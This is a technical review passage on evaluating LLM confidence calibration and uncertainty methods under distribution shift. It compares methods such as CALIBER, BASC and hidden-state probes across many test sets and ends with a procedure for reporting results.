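| Model | Test set | Accuracy with CALIBER (%) | ECE before training | ECE, best of four rivals | ECE, CALIBER |
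|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | BigMathDigits (ID) | 78.0 | 0.208 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| 7B | GPQA | 38.2 | 0.419 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 63.0 | 0.276 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| 30B | BigMathDigits (ID) | 81.7 | 0.137 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 30B | GPQA | 58.0 | 0.248 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 57.0 | 0.298 | 0.119 | 0.111 |

CALIBER removed most of the calibration error on both OOD sets, although it was trained only on mathematics. The mathematics results may slightly overstate its performance, because the team used the same 1,000 problems to choose the checkpoint and to report its score.

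Despite the low ECE, the 7B model's confidence was of little use on GPQA. Its Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have got with a constant confidence of 38.2%, its average accuracy. Its AUROC was only 0.585, so its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model did much better, with an AUROC of 0.731.

Training only for correct answers made the models more overconfident on GPQA. The 7B model's ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609 there but hardly changed on mathematics. Post-training on one subject can therefore harm calibration on another without affecting in-distribution results.

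Finlay and colleagues interpret the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, separately. Every method had an accuracy of about 5% on it, so there are few correct answers from which to estimate calibration. CALIBER lowered the 7B model's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.720 to 0.296, but the model's average confidence was still about 35%, far above its accuracy of 5%. For the 30B model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.399, slightly worse than a rival method's 0.374.

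In another experiment, the team swapped the targets of the two confidences. The swapped version of the 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028), but a higher ECE on TriviaQA (0.128 compared with 0.082) and SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296). As with the Laplace approximation, ID calibration was a poor predictor of calibration after the shift.

### Fitting confidence without correct answers

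*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents BASC, a calibration method that needs questions but no correct answers. The model answers each question twice, and the method records whether the two answers agree. It then fits a rising step function from an existing score to the rate of agreement. For example, if the pairs agree on 70 of 100 questions with a score near 0.9, a score of 0.9 becomes a confidence of about 0.7. After fitting, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

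Agreement is a substitute for accuracy, so the result can be only as good as the match between them. For all answers with confidence c,

|accuracy − c| ≤ |agreement − c| + |accuracy − agreement|

Fitting reduces the first term on the right. If a model repeats the same mistakes, the second term stays large.

The simpler version, BASC-TP, adjusts the average token probability of the whole reply. BASC-L makes the same adjustment to a new score that it learns from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network that represents the text so far.

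Zollo and colleagues tested three kinds of shift with up to nine open reasoning models. For the language shift, they divided mathematics problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance languages, then fitted on one group and tested on the other. They also tested shifts between two mathematics datasets, PolyMath and GSM8K, and among three question-answering datasets, SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table gives average ECE.

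| Source of confidence | Language shift | Mathematics shift | Question-answering shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| BASC-TP | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC-L | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Under language shift, BASC-L lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.08. Under the mathematics shift, BASC-TP did worse than the token probabilities it was meant to correct, although its ECE on the same two mathematics sets was only 0.045 without a shift. The team suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between the datasets, so a step function fitted on the first is wrong for the second. BASC-L was more robust to the mathematics shift, but it improved on plain token probabilities by only 0.006.

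An operator may be able to avoid this loss by refitting BASC on questions from the new source, which requires no correct answers. The experiments used 400 questions for fitting. Thresholds with conformal guarantees are harder to refit because they usually need labelled data.

### Probes of the model's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether its answer is right. Researchers collect answers to questions with known solutions, mark each as right or wrong and record the hidden state h at a chosen token. The simplest probe then learns a weight for each number in h and a constant b:

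confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))]

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers are correct. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer in each part and compare it with the correct one. The probes' input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. The table shows the probes' AUROC and ECE for the model R1-Distill-Llama-8B. MATH contains competition problems harder than GSM8K's, AIME is harder still, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

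| Training data | Test on GSM8K | Test on MATH | Test on AIME | Test on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82; 0.05 | 0.80; 0.08 | 0.69; 0.25 | 0.56; 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83; 0.04 | 0.84; 0.03 | 0.76; 0.28 | 0.63; 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77; 0.17 | 0.74; 0.19 | 0.81; 0.31 | 0.67; 0.07 |

The probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH as one trained on MATH. The probe trained on logic puzzles did not transfer well to mathematics, and its calibration worsened more than its ranking. On MATH, its AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.84, and its ECE was 0.19 instead of 0.03. On AIME, it had the highest AUROC of all the probes and the highest ECE. Even the probes trained on other mathematics problems were badly calibrated on AIME.

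A change in the model's accuracy could explain much of this pattern. A probe's labels are "right" and "wrong", so a fall in accuracy is a label shift for the probe. As in the toxic comments example, probabilities that fit one label frequency are wrong for another, even if the ranking is still good.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The paper uses probes that predict, from the question alone, how often the model will solve it. A version of the Brier score compares each prediction with the share of correct answers in 100 attempts. gpt-oss-20b solves about 96% of GSM8K problems and 4% of SimpleQA questions. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.86 on SimpleQA, which means it predicted near-certain success on almost every question. Random confidences would have scored 0.30. On MATH, where the model's accuracy is also 96%, the same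 probe scored 0.04.

Training a probe on more varied data helps. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, adding TriviaQA to a probe's GSM8K training data improved its score on SimpleQA from 0.60 to 0.04 without worsening its score on GSM8K. Adding TriviaQA did not consistently help on general exam questions.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared a probe with the confidence that a model states in words. They trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state just before the final answer, and tested it on three other sets of factual questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

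| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (ID) | 72.9 | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6 | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The TriviaQA probe stayed fairly well calibrated even where accuracy fell by more than 60 points. One likely reason is that the model gets about a quarter of TriviaQA's questions wrong, so the probe had plenty of examples of questions the model can't answer. GSM8K provides few such examples. On mathematics problems, the TriviaQA probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched accuracy.

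The comparison favours neither method on TriviaQA. On NQ-open, 28% of the replies contained no usable stated confidence, so the two figures cover different sets of answers, but the gap between 0.436 and 0.078 is too large for this to matter much.

Correcting the stated confidence afterwards worked well only on the source data. A step function fitted on TriviaQA lowered ECE there to 0.013, but average ECE on the other three sets was still 0.274. Xi and colleagues had more success fine-tuning a model to state the probe's scores as its own confidence. This lowered average ECE on those three sets from 0.542 to 0.113, and users don't need access to the model's hidden states.

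Like methods based on agreement, probes can be too confident when a model is consistently wrong. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of option order, the probe's average confidence was 0.67. Probes are also better at identifying which questions a model can answer than at picking the correct answer to a given question from several candidates.

Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence beat probes on five of seven datasets for gpt-oss-20b, even though each probe had trained on questions from the dataset it was tested on. On AIME, for example, the Brier score was 0.058 for stated confidence and 0.097 for the probe. For Olmo 3 and Qwen3-8B, probes did better on all seven. gpt-oss-20b was the only one of the three models that reasoned at length before replying, which may have helped. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B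 also reasoned in the other study and was badly overconfident.

These comparisons cover open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Users of closed models generally can't see the hidden states that a probe needs. They can ask the model how confident it is, but a recent large model can also be overconfident, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in Dai and Wang's tests. They can also use a version of BASC-L that takes its embeddings of the question and reply from a separate open model. Without a distribution shift, this version had an average ECE of 0.083, almost the same as the version that used the tested model's own hidden states.

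## Checking whether a conclusion holds on other test sets

A conclusion drawn from one OOD test set may not hold on another. For example, Bayesian-LoRA was better calibrated than temperature scaling on law questions but worse on engineering questions. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) note that most studies of generalisation use only one OOD test set per task. They tested whether a model that does unusually well on one set also does unusually well on others.

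### Accuracy on seven NLI test sets

The team used LoRA to fine-tune two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on only 128, 64 or 32 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model had to answer "yes" if the hypothesis followed and "no" if it didn't. The team removed neutral pairs because datasets label them differently, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Each model was then tested on seven other NLI datasets, including SciTail, which comes from science exams; WNLI, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to; and PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

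| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B does no better than guessing on PAWS, but a researcher who tested it only on MNLI would conclude that it generalises well. Which model looks better also depends on the test set. OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

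### Partial correlation between test sets

As a model learns the task, its accuracy tends to rise on most test sets at once. Accuracy on two OOD sets can therefore be strongly correlated only because both depend on ID accuracy. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy at many checkpoints during fine-tuning. For each OOD set d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The residual at checkpoint t is

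e_d(t) = OOD accuracy on d at t − f_d(ID accuracy at t)

This is the same idea as effective robustness, except that the trend comes from checkpoints of one model instead of from many models. The partial correlation of two test sets is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of their residuals:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂)

The invented example below uses four checkpoints and straight-line fits. Each test-set cell gives the measured accuracy, the accuracy expected from the fit, and the residual.

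| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | Test set A | Test set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52; 50; +2 | 50; 52; −2 |
| 2 | 70 | 53; 55; −2 | 60; 58; +2 |
| 3 | 80 | 58; 60; −2 | 66; 64; +2 |
| 4 | 90 | 67; 65; +2 | 68; 70; −2 |

Whenever the model does better than expected on A, it does worse than expected on B, so the partial correlation between its measured accuracies on the two sets is −1. The sets still appear to agree because the ordinary correlation is 0.81.

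In the real data, the partial correlations followed no general pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow with model size, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no consistent difference. A researcher who finds two test sets interchangeable for one model therefore can't assume the same for another model and drop one of them.

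Some of the negative correlations may only reflect differences in how often the right answer is "yes", much as with the toxicity datasets in BOSS. Chance may also contribute, since neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and there were only three training runs. OPT's OOD accuracy varied widely during training, while OLMo2's was steadier.

The experiments cover one task and models tuned on at most 128 examples. Models tuned on full training sets might behave more regularly. The team could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. The correlations are across checkpoints of one model, whereas most users of a benchmark compare different models or methods.

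### Accuracy rankings and shortcuts

OOD accuracy is often taken as evidence that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this for extractive question answering. They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One set of rankings used accuracy on five OOD datasets, and the other used reliance on five known shortcuts:

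- choosing an answer close to words from the question
- choosing the first name, place or date of the type that the question asks for
- choosing an answer near a rare word that also occurs in the question
- choosing an answer that contains words from the question
- choosing an answer of a typical length

To measure reliance on a shortcut, the team divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't. A model that scores 90% on the first group and 81% on the second has a relative drop of 10%.

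They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 39 pairs and disagree on 6, τ is (39 − 6)/45, or 0.73. The table compares each accuracy ranking with the models' average ranking on the five shortcuts.

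| Accuracy measured on | τ with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

Performance on SearchQA and Natural Questions was a much worse indicator of a model's reliance on shortcuts than in-distribution accuracy was. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the two datasets mainly test whether a model can handle their unusual passage formats, such as the markers between search results in SearchQA.

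The differences among the top four datasets are too small to matter. Reversing the order of one pair of models changes τ by 0.04, so NewsQA's advantage over SQuAD is equivalent to about one reversed pair. SQuAD also has a built-in advantage, because its accuracy and the reliance on shortcuts are measured on the same validation questions.

A high τ does not ensure that the best model ranks first on a dataset either. T5-large ranks first on NewsQA, by 0.6 points, although its average drop from the shortcuts is 4.65%. ELECTRA-large ranks first on SearchQA, and its average drop is the smallest of all the models, at 3.61%.

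The team then trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset separately and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts. The average drop was about 3% after training on SQuAD, NewsQA, AdversarialQA or Natural Questions, but 15% after TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA. So the same shortcuts can work on different datasets. TriviaQA was among the worst datasets for training a robust model, although its accuracy ranking agreed best with the shortcut ranking.

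This approach can test only for shortcuts that someone has already identified. Questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons, so a model that uses no shortcuts might also score lower on them.

### Rankings of uncertainty methods

Rankings of uncertainty methods may not carry over to other test sets in the same way as rankings of models by accuracy. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ranked 46 uncertainty methods by how well they identified bad answers from three small models (Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2). Their four datasets test short factual answers, long factual answers, faithfulness to a supplied text (RAGTruth) and refusal to describe things that don't exist.

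With the same model and different datasets, the average τ between rankings of the methods was only 0.09 to 0.13. This means that two rankings agreed on about 55% of the pairs of methods, compared with 50% by chance. With the same dataset and different models, τ was 0.71 for long factual answers and 0.66 for short ones, but only 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for refusals.

These four datasets involve different tasks, so the figures probably exaggerate how much a ranking changes when only the source of the data changes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares methods on four datasets for one kind of task, finding the right place on a computer screen. The average Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.79 when the dataset changed and 0.69 when the model changed. Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's τ for the same rankings. The equivalent values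 of τ would be roughly 0.6 and 0.5, still far above 0.13. But the task is very different from text classification and question answering, so this is only indirect evidence that rankings change less within one task.

The bottom of Agnimo and colleagues' rankings changed less than the top. The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. But *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), which tests text classifiers on new domains and languages, finds it the most reliable choice across languages and measures. Distance may work badly for generated answers because a wrong answer that a model writes itself need not be unusual for that model.

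On some datasets, nearly every method performs poorly. *PARALLAX* (2026) uses six datasets to test 22 methods of detecting false or unsupported statements. Two trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 on HaluBench, but all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Testing only on HaluBench would make the problem look nearly solved.

Agnimo and colleagues found that on RAGTruth, answer length alone predicted unsupported statements in Llama-2-13B's answers with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of their uncertainty methods achieved. Longer answers contained such statements more often.

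The data used to set a threshold can also change how methods rank. Bakman and colleagues' threshold tests compared 19 methods, including a score based on Llama-3-8B's attention patterns. When the threshold was set on other trivia questions, this score had the smallest error, 2.7 percentage points. Its error was 26.1 points, the third largest, when the threshold was set on school mathematics problems.

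### Keeping the test set and changing the training data

When results differ between two test sets, one of them may be harder. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* by keeping each test set fixed and changing the confidence method's training data. They trained more than 2,000 probes, each on the same number of examples, with training data at five distances from the test data.

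The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on three question-answering datasets with short answers. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio (0 is random, 1 is perfect). Sequence probability, the probability the model assigns to its whole answer, needs no training, so its score does not depend on the training data.

| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Distance and probability combined | Sequence probability |
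|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset (ID) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe is the best method on ID data, but it does worse than sequence probability in every OOD setting. The combined method's score falls from 0.59 to −0.14 when it is trained on a single other dataset, although it looks robust on the mildest OOD test. The choice of layer makes a difference of 0.09 on ID data and 0.49 after training on a different task, so its importance is hard to see from ID results alone.

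The plain baseline, sequence probability, fails on long answers, with a score of −0.01. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on in-distribution data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data. A conclusion drawn from short answers therefore doesn't hold for long ones.

Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier papers on such probes, which disagree about how robust the probes are. No two papers used the same combination of OOD datasets, 54% tested only one kind of shift, and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how the papers tested the probes.

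### Why pooled results can mislead

Researchers sometimes combine several datasets and report one AUROC for all the answers. Suppose two datasets are the same size and a model is right on half of each. Method A gives right answers a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8 in the first dataset, and 0.4 and 0.3 in the second. Its AUROC is 1 within each dataset.

In the pooled data, a quarter of the comparisons pair a right answer from the second dataset with a wrong one from the first. A gets all of these wrong and the rest right, so its pooled AUROC is 0.75. If Method B has an AUROC of 0.8 within each dataset and uses the same scale in both, its pooled AUROC is also 0.8, which is higher than A's even though A does better on each dataset separately.

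In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) looked for such reversals among 35 uncertainty methods. They used about 11,000 saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B to exam questions, questions about a passage, mathematics problems and trivia. In half of the data, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 238 of the 595 pairs. Some mixture of the tasks reversed the result for 62 of those pairs, and 55 of the reversals also appeared in the other half of the data. They searched for mixtures that caused reversals, so these counts do not measure how often realistic mixtures would cause them.

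A pooled AUROC can also be high because a score separates easy questions from hard ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which confidence depended only on the question's difficulty. This confidence score had an AUROC of 0.83, although it was the same for right and wrong answers to the same question. If one dataset is much harder than another, a method can score well on the pooled data just by recognising which dataset a question comes from.

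Pooling is still appropriate when a system will use one threshold for questions from every source, but the comparison then holds only for the mixture of sources tested.

### A reporting procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a study of uncertainty under shift:

1. Before seeing any results, name the kinds of shift that the conclusion should cover and choose several test sets for each, at more than one distance from the ID data. Include datasets that earlier papers used.
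2. Fix the uncertainty measures, the rule for grading answers and the method of choosing a checkpoint at the same time.
3. Run simple baselines on the same answers, such as softmax or sequence probability and answer length. Test every method on ID data too.
4. Repeat the training with different random seeds, and give an interval for each result and for each difference between methods.
5. Report accuracy and average confidence beside every uncertainty score.
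6. Give the results for each dataset before any average, including the datasets on which the method fails.

Choosing the test sets in advance prevents researchers from keeping only those that favour their method. It also avoids the milder problem of designing a method around the test results. After seeing that sequence probability was robust for short answers, Stacey and colleagues designed a method that relies on it more as inputs become less familiar. The method did well on the same short-answer datasets, but we can't tell from those results how it would do on new ones. On long answers, it was close to chance in every OOD setting.

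BOSS selects datasets by how much accuracy one model loses on them. This inflates the average drop, so papers that select datasets this way must warn readers about it. Using older public datasets makes results comparable across papers, but at least one test set should be newer than the model.

Several test sets are necessary because a few wins can easily be luck. If two methods are equally good and each test set is like a coin toss, one method will win on every test set 25% of the time with three test sets and about 3% of the time with six. Test sets that share a source or a shortcut provide less evidence than independent ones.

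Reweighted ID data can't replace labelled test sets either. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* shows that accuracy estimates based on reweighting can be too optimistic when the shift involves variables the model can't capture.

The grading rule can decide the result, so researchers who choose the rule afterwards can often choose the winner. Of the 62 reversals that Movahhedrad and colleagues found, only 13 held in the second half of the data under all three of their definitions of a correct answer. One definition required answers to questions about a passage to match the reference exactly.

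Confidence intervals for the difference between two methods have to reflect both the choice of test questions and the randomness of training. To account for the choice of questions, researchers can draw a random sample of the test questions with replacement, recalculate the difference on that sample, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Both methods must use the same sample each time, so that an unusually hard sample affects them equally.

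Accuracy varies randomly between training runs, so a model has to be trained several times, and three runs give only a rough estimate. OPT 30B's accuracy of 86.0 on MNLI has a reported spread of 3.9 points. If this is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the average of three runs extends about 10 points on either side. OPT's 2-point lead over OLMo2 on MNLI could therefore be due to chance, but OLMo2's 20-point lead on PAWS is too large for variation between runs to explain.
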